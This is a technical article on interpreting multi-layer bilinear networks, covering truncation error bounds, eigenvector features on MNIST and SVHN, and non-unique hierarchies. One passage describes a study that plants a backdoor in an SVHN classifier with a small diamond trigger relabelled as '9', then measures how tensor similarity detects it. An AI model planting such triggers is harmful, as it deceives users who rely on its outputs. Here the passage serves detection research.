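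To truncate the bond to r features, we keep only the first r columns. In the core below, this deletes the interaction matrices of the dropped features. In the core above, it deletes the corresponding rows and columns of every interaction matrix. The result is a smaller χ-net that still runs like an ordinary neural network. For three layers, the new cores are

f′ᵢ = Vᵢ₊₁ᵀ fᵢ(Vᵢ ⊗ Vᵢ) for i = 1, 2, 3

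ODT computes all the eigenvectors from the original network before it deletes anything, which Leys and colleagues call parallel truncation. Sequential truncation instead computes each new projection from the tensor produced by the previous ones. This can take much less computation for large data tensors. But applying it to one branch after another would be awkward for a χ-net, because the second copy of a core would get a different projection from the first and the copies would no longer have the same weights.

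After truncation, the network's cores are in general only approximately isometric, although Dooms and colleagues write that they stay isometric. If the squared entries of an interaction matrix sum to one, deleting nonzero entries makes the sum smaller. Anyone who wants to apply ODT again to the truncated network should therefore re-orthogonalise it first.

### What the algorithm costs

The running time is O(L·h⁴), where L is the number of layers and h is the width. It grows only linearly with depth, even though the unfolded tree doubles in size with every layer. Each core is an h by h² matrix, and its RQ decomposition takes about h⁴ operations. Multiplying R into the next core and moving a Gram matrix down by one bond also take about h⁴ operations each. Finding the eigenvectors takes only about h³ operations per bond.

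Memory grows as h³ because the algorithm has to write out each core in full. Dooms and colleagues report that running time is rarely a problem, but memory is the main obstacle for wide models. A core of width 256 fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory, but one of width 4,096 would have 69 billion entries and take up about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

### How much can truncation change the network?

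The theory of the hierarchical SVD provides a limit on the error. Choose a tolerance ε, and let χ and χ′ stand for the unfolded tensors before and after truncation. If at every bond

(sum of s² over the dropped directions) ≤ ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) × (sum of s² over all directions)

then ‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖. The norm ‖χ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The unfolded tree of an L-layer network has 2^(L+1) − 1 places where truncation inserts a projection. With three layers, there are 15: eight copies of bond 1, four of bond 2, two of bond 3 and one of bond 4. For a relative error of at most 10%, each bond may then lose no more than 0.067% of the squared norm.

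The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. Each projection removes a part of the tensor that is perpendicular to everything it keeps. Inserting another projection therefore raises the squared error by at most the squared error it would cause if applied alone to the original network. These bounds sum to at most ε²‖χ‖² over all 15 places. A direction dropped from bond 1 counts eight times in this sum, and one dropped from bond 4 counts once.

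Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, give this bound for general trees, along with a comparison to the best possible approximation. With the 15 projections here, the error is at most √15, or about 3.9, times the smallest error that any tree with the same number of features at each bond could achieve, including trees whose copies have different weights.

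Dooms and colleagues cite Grasedyck and Grelier and colleagues for their proof, but print a different condition:

‖Gᵢ‖² − ‖G′ᵢ‖² ≤ ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) × ‖Gᵢ‖²

Here G′ᵢ is the truncated Gram matrix, and the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A Gram matrix is symmetric, so its squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are squared singular values, as Grelier and colleagues state in their truncation algorithm. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) likewise obtains the singular values as square roots of the eigenvalues. The printed condition therefore sums the fourth powers of the singular values, but the proof needs the sum of their squares.

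The difference matters when a bond has many weak directions. Suppose one direction has s² = 1 and a hundred others have s² = 0.01 each. Dropping the hundred weak directions removes half of the squared norm, which is a relative error of 0.71. The loss measured in fourth powers is 0.01 out of 1.01, or about 1%. In a three-layer network, this truncation satisfies the printed condition with ε = 0.39, so the actual error is almost twice the supposed maximum.

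The correct condition uses squared singular values. Written with the Gram matrix, it has the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, in place of the squared Frobenius norm. The mistake may come from a nearby sentence in which Dooms and colleagues describe the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix as singular values. If they were, the printed condition would be correct. The mistake does not affect the ranking of directions, since squares and fourth powers give the same order, or any accuracy measured directly on a truncated network.

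Even the correct bound does not show how much the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, will change. It limits the change in the tensor's entries without accounting for which images occur in practice. For a given input x, including its constant, it implies only that the scores of a three-layer network change by at most ε‖χ‖ times the eighth power of the length of x. For an input of length 10, that power is 100 million, and a much smaller change in the scores can alter the predicted class. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, so for now researchers have to run the truncated network on data to measure how much accuracy it has lost.

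## Are the hierarchies sparse and readable?

Two studies apply these methods to trained networks with more than one bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues built eigenvector trees for a two-layer digit classifier, and Dooms and colleagues used ODT to find shared features in a three-layer one. Both obtained recognisable images. Most of the interaction matrices in the three-layer network are also sparse, but largely because the lower layers do very little multiplying.

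### Low rank, sparse and readable are different properties

Papers on bilinear networks often use "low-rank", "sparse" and "interpretable" together to describe the networks' features. These words cover four properties, and a network can have any of them without the others.

| Property | Meaning | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | A few directions carry most of the weight | The weights |
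| Sparse interactions | Each feature depends on only a few pairs of features in the layer below | The weights and a choice of features |
| Sparse activations | Any one input activates only a few features | The features and real inputs |
| Readability | A person can say what a feature responds to | The features and a person |

An interaction matrix's rank does not determine how sparse it is. The matrix for (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)² has rank 1 and 10,000 entries, all equal to 1, while the matrix for x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² has rank 100 and only 100 nonzero entries.

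Rank also depends on where we cut a tensor. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025) notes that a full-rank matrix can split into pieces joined by small bonds once we rearrange its entries into an array with more axes, while a low-rank matrix may need large bonds. Similarly, a core in a χ-net can have high rank on its own even though the whole network uses only a few directions of the bond next to it.

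Looking for low rank isn't always reasonable, either. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on describing a network's activations with quadratic features, warns that these activations typically span all dimensions, so a method based purely on rank can miss much of their structure.

An eigenvector tree has sparse interactions by construction, even in a network with random weights. The useful things to check are therefore how many eigenvalues are large and whether the images make sense.

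A shared-basis hierarchy has no such guarantee. ODT doesn't optimise interaction matrices for sparsity, so any sparsity in them is a real finding. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues note in *Deep Interpretable Models*, a short online summary of the χ-net paper, that the algorithm optimises for rank and sparse structure emerges anyway.

A short list of terms makes a readable explanation more likely, although someone still has to read the explanation to check. Gauderis and colleagues partly justify using sparsity as a measure of readability by deriving a condition under which compressing a model's structure guarantees shorter explanations. But they also say that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power.

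### The two-layer MNIST network

Pearce and colleagues trained a network with an embedding, two bilinear layers and an unembedding on MNIST's 60,000 training images. The network has 300 dimensions and no biases or normalisation. They regularised it with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, and latent noise, which is random noise they added to every layer's input with about a third of that input's standard deviation.

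Let P and N be the eigenvectors for the prominent positive and negative eigenvalues that each digit typically has in the second layer. For the digit 6, their children in the first layer look as follows:

| Second-layer eigenvector | First-layer eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues | First-layer eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| P (raises the score for 6) | Sharp strokes specific to a 6 | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
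| N (lowers the score for 6) | Sharp strokes unlike a 6 | Vague shapes like a 6 |

The published images are for the digits 6 and 9, but Pearce and colleagues report seeing the pattern across the digits. They hypothesize that it helps the network distinguish a real 6 from a lookalike. Both activate the vague 6 shapes under N, which lowers the score, but only a real 6 has the exact strokes that activate P strongly enough to outweigh them.

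They did not test this hypothesis, and the squares in the second layer make the story more complicated. Suppose that the eigenvalues of P and N are 1 and −1. The score is then

y = (sharp 6 − vague non-6)² − (sharp non-6 − vague 6)²

where each name stands for the total contribution of that group of first-layer eigenvectors. The table works this out for four imaginary images, with invented numbers.

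| Image | Sharp 6 | Vague non-6 | Sharp non-6 | Vague 6 | Score for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Lookalike | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Lookalike with an extra non-6 stroke | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Very different digit | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | −6.75 |

The first two rows behave as Pearce and colleagues suggest. But in the third, adding a stroke that doesn't belong in a 6 raises the score, because the stroke and the vague 6 shape cancel inside N. In the last row, the vague non-6 shape on its own adds 2.25 to the score for a 6, and only the sharp non-6 strokes make the total negative. Whether real images ever produce these odd cases would have to be tested.

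A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs is also what a single product looks like after an eigendecomposition. If we factor the difference of squares, the score becomes

y = (sharp 6 + vague 6 − sharp non-6 − vague non-6) × (sharp 6 + sharp non-6 − vague 6 − vague non-6)

The first factor is the evidence for a 6 minus the evidence against it. The second is how much sharp strokes outweigh vague shapes. If the pattern holds, the network roughly multiplies "looks like a 6" by "has sharp strokes". Pearce and colleagues don't describe it this way, and the factors would be less tidy if the eigenvalues differed in size. Still, the product seems easier to understand than two competing squares, which suggests that the eigenvectors are not always the most readable form of the tree.

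Training also affects how readable the images are. Pearce and colleagues suspect that latent noise improves the transfer of features between layers, because a feature has to be strong to stand out from the noise. In their comparison of MNIST networks, latent noise raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34% and cleaned up the edges of the images. Weight decay smoothed out fine-grained noise but reduced accuracy somewhat. Using both gave the same accuracy as using neither, but the images were much cleaner.

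MNIST may also be an unusually easy case, because all its digits are centred and fill much of the image. Pearce and colleagues expect that if each digit took up only one quadrant, a single eigenvector would contain unrelated features for all four. They expect the same problem in language models, where each input uses only a small part of the vocabulary. They conclude that eigenvectors alone will not be enough to separate such features.

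### The three-layer SVHN network

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Like MNIST, it is labelled by digit, but its images are much messier. Dooms and colleagues chose it as a compromise between MNIST, which linear models can solve, and ImageNet, which requires huge models. They converted the photographs to greyscale, added Gaussian noise and trained a χ-net for 20 epochs. The network has three bilinear layers with constant inputs and 256 dimensions in each bond. It classifies about 85% of the test images correctly.

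The paper shows the six most important embedding features after ODT as images, along with the six most important interaction matrices of each core. The images include edge detectors, which respond to a boundary in one part of the picture, and rough digit shapes, called proto-digits in the paper. The interaction matrices in the first two cores are nearly empty. The constant input also stays in its own dimension, although nothing in the algorithm requires this.

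The top core is denser. Its effective input dimension is about 13, so it combines roughly 13 features into the scores for the ten digits. A dense matrix on 13 features has 91 distinct interaction weights for each digit, which is far fewer than the 32,896 for 256 features but still too many to read easily. Dooms and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors of the top core for each digit, as in a one-layer network.

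These eigenvectors are directions in a bond, so they have to be traced back to the image. The lower layers act mostly linearly, so Dooms and colleagues trace the eigenvectors through the linear parts alone. The strongest eigenvector for each digit then looks like a typical example of that digit. Dooms and colleagues also show weaker eigenvectors for 2, 5 and 8. The second positive one often picks out the digit's most salient stroke, across a range of positions. The negative ones tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 to make it look like a 9.

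Dooms and colleagues also use these features to explain one prediction, for a 3 that resembles a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect is for the digit 9. Many features with small negative effects then lower the score for 9, leaving 3 slightly ahead. The few features that are easiest to read would therefore suggest the wrong answer, and the explanation depends on the many small terms. The paper describes the calculation as multiplying each eigenvalue by the feature's overlap with the image, but the exact formula uses the squared overlap, so it's unclear how closely its importance scores match the actual contributions.

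### Sparse because the middle layers mostly add

In the first two cores, interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm, so these layers mostly compute weighted sums. Dooms and colleagues describe the operation as sparsely summing certain features and as fully linear.

A sparse interaction matrix is weak evidence that a layer combines features selectively. With 256 features and a constant, the matrix has 66,049 entries, of which only 513 are in the constant's row or column. A layer that didn't multiply features together would use only those 513 entries, leaving more than 99% of each matrix empty even if every output were a sum of all 256 features.

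A better test is how many features each sum contains. Dooms and colleagues say the first two layers combine only a handful of features at a time, which would make the sums sparse as well. The displayed matrices seem to support this, but they are only the top six in each core. The paper doesn't give the number of terms per feature for the rest.

If the 90% figure refers to the squared norm, the product terms still have a norm about a third as large as that of the constant terms. If it refers to the norm itself, their norm is almost half as large.

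Their effect on real images also depends on how large the activations are. Suppose a feature in the second bond depends on a single feature a below it, with 90% of the squared norm in the constant's row and column. Its activation could be

b = 1.34a + 0.32a²

| Activation a | Linear term | Product term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 32 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the linear term dominates for small activations and the product term for large ones. To find out which case applies, researchers would have to run images through the network and compare the two kinds of term, or delete the products from the lower cores and measure the accuracy. Dooms and colleagues don't report doing either.

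### What the digit images leave out

Linearly tracing an eigenvector discards every product in the first two layers. A feature that computes a₁ + a₂ + 3a₁a₂ appears as the sum of the images for a₁ and a₂. When both activations are 1, the feature's activation is 5, but the sum accounts for 2 of it. A feature that computes only a₁a₂ would appear as a blank image.

The digit images are therefore linear approximations to what the top core's eigenvectors respond to. They show which parts of an image each eigenvector adds up, but not which parts the lower layers multiply together. A hierarchy of bilinear features was supposed to reveal those products.

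We can also see what the network would be if the approximation were perfect. Write M for the linear map from the image to the input of the top core, and m for its constant part. If vᵢ and λᵢ are an eigenvector and eigenvalue of the top core for some digit, the score is

y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·(Mx + m))² = Σᵢ λᵢ((Mᵀvᵢ)·x + vᵢ·m)²

The expression leaves out the top core's own constant input, which only changes the second term in the bracket. It is a weighted sum of squared overlaps with the images Mᵀvᵢ, so a single bilinear layer could compute it. The three-layer network can express polynomials of degree eight, but this version has degree two. To the extent that the digit images are a complete description, the hierarchy reduces to one layer of multiplication on top of a linear map.

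The near-linearity is still a discovery, since someone looking at the trained weights would not know that two of the three layers mostly add. It also makes the network easier to understand, because we can draw a sum of images as an image. But it provides very little evidence about whether people could read a hierarchy in which every layer multiplies.

### How much composition does SVHN require?

If the lower layers barely multiply, adding them should barely improve accuracy. Dooms and colleagues trained χ-nets with one to four layers, along with ordinary ReLU networks for comparison:

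| Network | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches 23% accuracy. The first bilinear layer adds about 61 percentage points, and the next three together add 2.7. Going from one layer to three, as in the network that Dooms and colleagues decompose, removes about a tenth of the errors. The ReLU networks gain just as little from depth, so the small gain is probably due to the task, at least for networks of this size and kind. The table gives one figure per network without error bars, so it is hard to interpret the smallest differences, such as the 0.4 points between one and two χ-net layers.

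Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN for a different purpose, with some of the training images deliberately mislabelled. It still classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

One layer probably helps so much partly because it can handle reversed contrast. A house number can be light on a dark wall or dark on a light one. A linear template that gives a high score to a light 3 gives a low score to the same 3 in dark paint, whereas a squared overlap gives a pattern and its negative the same score. The network needs only one layer of squares to do this.

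In the depth table, a single-layer model scores 83.8% on SVHN and a deeper one scores 85.4%. This gap is too small to support the online summary's description of SVHN as a task that single-layer models can't solve. Dooms and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say that ODT identifies shallow circuits and that deeper models may contain complex interactions across layers, which will be harder to interpret.

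MNIST is even less demanding. One-layer networks already reach about 98% accuracy, so the two-layer network has little to gain from composing features. Its trees still contain products of first-layer features, unlike the linear tracing in the SVHN study, because the network has no constant input and so can't pass anything through a layer linearly. Every path from the image to a score therefore includes two multiplications, whether or not the task requires them.

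### What each study measured

| | Two-layer MNIST network | Three-layer SVHN network |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | One prominent positive and one prominent negative second-layer eigenvalue for most digits | Effective dimensions of the bonds, and accuracy after truncation |
| Sparse interactions | Guaranteed by the eigendecomposition | About 90% of the norm of the first two cores in constant interactions, and pictures of the top matrices |
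| Sparse activations | Not measured | Not measured across images; one worked example with a long tail of small terms |
| Readability | The researchers' own descriptions of selected images | The researchers' own descriptions of selected images |

The SVHN study has the stronger evidence on rank because it shows that about 70% of the dimensions can be removed without any loss of accuracy. Neither study shows that only a few features are active at a time. Pearce and colleagues say that their features need not have sparse activations, and they use "feature" loosely for any direction that looks interpretable.

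In both studies, readability is the claim with the weakest evidence. Neither study asked people to describe the images without seeing the labels, or compared such descriptions with descriptions of images from randomly chosen directions. Unlabelled images would be a better test because it is easy to recognise a 3 in an image labelled "digit 3". The evidence would be more convincing if people could use the images to predict which inputs the network gets wrong.

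Dooms and colleagues might reply that this is the wrong standard. They criticise interpretability research for picking out convenient examples, and argue that it should look for mechanisms that are important in the model, whether or not people find them natural. By that standard, a low-rank description that preserves accuracy is a success in itself. This is partly reasonable, but they also present the digit images as highly interpretable, and that claim has to be judged by a human standard.

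### Tasks that need products

A fairer test of these hierarchies would use a task that one bilinear layer cannot do. For example, suppose four inputs are each 1 or −1, and the network has to output their product, x₁x₂x₃x₄. If all 16 combinations are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with every constant, linear term and pairwise product, so the best quadratic approximation (by squared error) is to always output zero. Two layers can solve the task exactly by computing x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ first and then multiplying them. A method that finds hierarchies should recover those two intermediate features or equivalent ones.

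No published study appears to have extracted a hierarchy from a multi-layer bilinear network on a task like this. The wider literature is also small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive works on interpretability and ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods for language models.

Several recent studies do train bilinear networks on arithmetic, which sounds like a natural choice. The favourite task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. But *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) shows that a network with a single bilinear hidden layer can express it. If x and y are lists that contain a 1 at the position of the number they represent and 0 elsewhere, the output for answer l is

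Σₛ xₛ yₗ₋ₛ

with the positions wrapping around. Each term multiplies just two inputs. The same goes for any operation on two numbers in this format, including modular multiplication, because we can always write its table of answers as a sum of pairwise products. Such tasks need multiplication but no composition across layers.

The results on modular arithmetic are about single layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one bilinear layer on modular addition and tracked its weights. The layer first memorised the training examples, and later its accuracy on new ones jumped from chance to perfect. The weights kept reorganising after the jump, and the wave-like patterns the layer uses to add numbers settled only near the end of training.

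In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared bilinear and ordinary networks on addition and multiplication modulo 97. For each possible answer, they built a matrix of the network's scores over all pairs of inputs and compared its structure with that of the true operation. They report that networks with multiplicative layers recover the true structure, unlike those with ordinary activation functions. Their theoretical argument suggests that this is because, under idealised training, a network learns the components of an interaction matrix independently of each other. This argument covers only a single matrix, not features that pass from one layer to the next.

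They also tested repeated operations, such as adding 1 many times, by extracting a table of transitions from the network and raising it to a power. This composition happened outside the network, so it doesn't test a stack of layers either.

Recurrent networks come closer, since they apply the same layer repeatedly. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), each step multiplies the network's current state by the next input. On modular addition, these networks scored 100% on sequences of length 500 for every modulus tested, from 2 to 50, while the transformers scored below 20% at that length. Bilinear maps can evidently learn computations with hundreds of successive multiplications. But this experiment measures accuracy, and a network can be accurate without having readable features.

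Language is a harder test, and here too researchers have trained the models without extracting a hierarchy. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare checkpoints of a two-layer bilinear attention model trained on text. The comparison shows when the model changes but not which features it builds. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* measures the performance of 500-million-parameter models, and Riggs lists interpreting them as the next step.

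Board games may be the most promising middle ground, because their rules provide a known answer to compare against. In Othello, a player may place a piece on an empty square if a straight line from it crosses one or more of the opponent's pieces and then reaches one of the player's own. These conditions must all hold at once, so the natural formula is a product.

Existing work on Othello uses OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts. Researchers had already found that its activations encode the board state linearly if pieces are labelled "current player" and "opponent" instead of black and white. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the model represents a square and its colour as a product of two separate parts. The method uses probes, which are small models trained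 to read information from activations, so it does not derive the products from the weights.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to find individual neurons that follow rules of the game, such as detecting when a diagonal move becomes legal. Switching off the neurons for one pattern damaged the model's predictions for that pattern about five to ten times as much as for control patterns. This is better evidence than a recognisable image because it connects a readable rule to the model's behaviour. But OthelloGPT is an ordinary transformer, so its neurons can't be described exactly as products of earlier features.

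A bilinear network trained on Othello would allow a direct comparison between learned features and the game's known rules. A move that captures three pieces in a row is legal if the starting square is empty, the next three squares hold opposing pieces and the one after that holds the player's own. This is a product of five conditions, which is too many for two bilinear layers but not for three. If the network computes this product directly, its first layer should contain features for pairs of neighbouring squares, and its second layer should join them into longer lines. It might instead find a shortcut that adds up evidence without forming the full product, as the SVHN network seems to do.

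## Does a network determine a single hierarchy?

A network does not determine a single hierarchy. Several hierarchies can produce the same outputs, and even the weights do not determine which directions in a bond count as features. ODT and the eigenvector tree make this choice by convention, so some of their results depend on the convention as well as the network.

### One function, two hierarchies

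Two networks can compute the same function, x₁²x₂², without sharing any intermediate feature. A "square network" could compute x₁x₂ in its first layer and square it in the second. A "product network" could compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in the second.

We can compare them by unfolding each one into a tensor with 16 entries and four inputs, each of which receives x. For instance, entry 1212 is the weight on x₁·x₂·x₁·x₂, where the first two factors enter one copy of the first core and the last two enter the other.

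| Entries | Square network | Product network | Difference | Averaged over all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1212, 1221, 2112, 2121 | ¼ each | 0 | ¼ each | ⅙ each |
| 1122, 2211 | 0 | ½ each | −½ each | ⅙ each |
| The other ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norm | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The six entries in the first two rows all multiply x₁²x₂², so only their sum affects the output. The sum is 1 for both networks, so the difference between their tensors gives zero on every input, even though its norm is 0.87. Averaging each tensor over all orderings of its indices removes the part that doesn't affect the output and gives the same tensor for both networks.

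In a deep network, symmetrising each core removes only some of the invisible weight. It accounts for reorderings that swap the two inputs of a core, but not those that move an input from one core to another. Four inputs can be paired in three ways, and the square and product networks differ in which pairings they use. The number of arrangements grows rapidly with depth.

| Bilinear layers | Inputs to the unfolded tree | Orderings of the inputs | Orderings covered by symmetrising each core | Distinct arrangements left |
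|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 315 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2.1 × 10¹³ | 32,768 | 638,512,875 |

### How common is this ambiguity?

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give a closely related example. They study when a network's outputs fix its weights, for networks whose only nonlinear step raises each unit to a fixed power. Their example has two outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference, and squares again. Another forms x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and gets the second output by subtraction:

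(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)²

A single squaring step in these networks, together with the linear maps around it, has only one possible set of weights, apart from reordering and rescaling the units. The ambiguity appears only when the steps are stacked.

Such cases may be rare. In squaring networks with at least two outputs and layers that never get wider, Usevich and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many choices compute the same function, again not counting reordering and rescaling. They conjecture that only one does.

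The theorem doesn't cover the networks in the earlier studies. If we rewrite the MNIST network's layers as squares, each layer has 600 units on 300 inputs, so each layer is wider than its input, and its output weights come in linked pairs. The theorem also excludes squaring networks with a single output, but the eigenvector tree decomposes one score at a time.

Other uniqueness results apply to different activation functions. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) relies on activation functions that are powers of a high enough degree. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks with certain polynomial activations, but its general result depends on an open conjecture. Training might also favour the same hierarchy every time, but only comparing separately trained networks would show this.

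### What this means for ODT

Dooms and colleagues symmetrise each core of a χ-net but not the whole tree, so the norm that ODT uses to rank directions can include weight that has no effect on the output. They don't discuss this, but we can derive the consequences from small examples.

Mixing the square and product networks gives

y = t(x₁x₂)² + (1 − t)(x₁²)(x₂²)

This equals x₁²x₂² for every value of t. However, the singular values that ODT assigns to the three first-layer features depend on t.

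| t | Singular value of x₁x₂ | Singular value of x₁² and of x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| ⅔ | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

With t = 0.9, ODT would keep x₁x₂ and drop the others. With t = 0.1, it would do the reverse. Either truncation preserves 90% of the output, so both are good compressions, but they describe the same function with entirely different features. (With t = ⅔, the unfolded tensor is exactly the fully symmetrised one.)

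Truncation can also fail completely. Consider a network that computes

y = 0.1(x₃²)² + (x₁x₂)² − (x₁²)(x₂²)

The last two terms cancel, so the output is 0.1x₃⁴. ODT nevertheless gives x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂² singular values of 0.5 each, and x₃² only 0.1. If we keep only the top three features of this bond, the truncated network always outputs zero, although the tensor has changed by only about 11%. Removing those three features instead would not change the output, but removing any one of them alone would. Without x₁x₂, for example, the output would also include −x₁²x₂². A ranking of single directions can't show that the three features are unnecessary as a group.

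Symmetrising a tensor never increases its norm, so the truncation error bound still holds. But a trained network might contain a lot of cancelling weight or almost none, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of the amount.

For two layers without a constant input, the measurement would be fairly cheap. Let λᵢ be the second layer's eigenvalues for one score, Fᵢ the first layer's interaction matrix for the i-th eigenvector, and T the unfolded tensor. Averaging over the three pairings gives

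‖Sym(T)‖² = ⅓(‖T‖² + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼ tr(FᵢFⱼFᵢFⱼ))

where tr is the trace. For the square network, this is ⅓(¼ + ¼) = ⅙, which matches the norm of 0.41 in the first table. With 300 dimensions, the sum takes about 2.4 trillion multiplications per score, which is easy for a modern graphics card. With three layers, there are 315 arrangements instead of three, and many of them no longer follow the tree.

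### Comparing whole networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure of similarity between networks that ignores differences with no effect on the output. Their "tensor similarity" is the cosine of the angle between two networks' unfolded tensors. If the tensors are fully symmetrised, the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. A recursion computes the similarity one layer at a time without writing out either tensor.

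In deep networks, this recursion symmetrises only within each layer, because reordering inputs across cores would destroy the tree structure that makes it fast. Layerwise symmetrisation isn't enough to match tensors one to one with functions, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who acknowledge the restriction, suggest that it is. The square and product networks have identical outputs, but their tensors have no nonzero entries in common, so their layerwise similarity is 0. A similarity of 1 still guarantees that two functions match up to scale, but a low similarity doesn't show that they differ.

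Most of the paper's experiments avoid this problem by using a single bilinear layer. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in an SVHN classifier by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time. To see how clearly each measure reflected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the backdoor's introduction and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

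| Measure | Gap in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images and shows which digit changed.

Tensor similarity can also count weights that real inputs never use. In a toy task, one-layer networks had to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10 and so almost never the answer, the correlation was 0.61.

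The paper's language model has two attention layers, so the missing reorderings could affect its results. Their omission probably matters less when comparing checkpoints from one training run, which likely share much of their structure.

### What the weights leave open

A network's weights contain more information than its outputs. The square network's bond contains only x₁x₂, and no change of basis can turn that into x₁². But the weights don't determine the individual features within a bond. Any invertible change of basis leaves the scores unchanged, so the product network's features could equally be x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂². In a bond of width 256, the change-of-basis matrix has 65,536 free entries.

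Some architectures have less freedom. Transformers have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it carries the input's basis through all the layers. The products inside a bilinear layer are also more constrained than its outputs, because entry-by-entry multiplication generally allows only reordering the products, rescaling, and swapping the two factors. A researcher could use these products as features, although they may be harder to interpret.

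ODT's ranking depends on the units of the input. For y = x₁² + x₂², the two inputs rank equally. If we record the second input as z = 10x₂, the same function becomes x₁² + 0.01z², and z ranks far below x₁. Pixels all have the same units, so ODT's ranking is natural for images, but dividing each pixel by its typical variation would change it.

The constant input adds another choice, because it allows us to shift a feature's zero point. Suppose b = a², and a is usually around 3. In terms of the deviation d = a − 3, we get

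b = d² + 6d + 9

The share of the interaction matrix's squared norm that involves the constant is zero in the first form and 99% in the second. ODT sets the zero point by making features perpendicular to the constant in weight space. Centring features on their average activation would give a different split. The dominance of constant interactions in the SVHN network's lower cores therefore depends partly on ODT's choice of zero point.

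### Repeated eigenvalues

Even after ODT fixes a convention, directions with equal eigenvalues can be rotated freely among themselves, as in the earlier example y = h₁h₂. Products of perpendicular features can easily cause such ties, because ODT squares the interaction matrices, which makes the eigenvalues λ and −λ equal.

Exactly equal eigenvalues are unlikely in trained networks, but nearly equal ones make eigenvectors unstable. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix with diagonal entries 1 + g and 1 turns the eigenvectors further when the gap g is smaller.

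| Gap between the eigenvalues | Rotation of the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 32° |

The plane containing both eigenvectors is much more stable, provided the other eigenvalues are well separated from these two. When eigenvalues are close, it is therefore safer to report the plane than to interpret each image in it.

### Splitting and merging concepts

Requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular makes them unique when no two eigenvalues are equal, but real concepts often overlap. Suppose a network detects the digit 1 at two slants, represented by unit vectors a and b that are 60 degrees apart. If the score is (a·x)² + (b·x)², its eigenvectors point along a + b, with eigenvalue 1.5, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.5, so neither eigenvector represents one of the slants. An image of a − b would show one slant in its positive regions and the other in its negative regions,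 much like the second positive eigenvector that Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found for the digit 1.

Merging is the opposite problem, as in the version of MNIST that Pearce and colleagues imagine, where each digit occupies only one quadrant. To see why one eigenvector might cover all four quadrants, write p₁, …, p₄ for the same stroke in each. Two possible scores are

(p₁·x)² + (p₂·x)² + (p₃·x)² + (p₄·x)²

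(p₁·x + p₂·x + p₃·x + p₄·x)²

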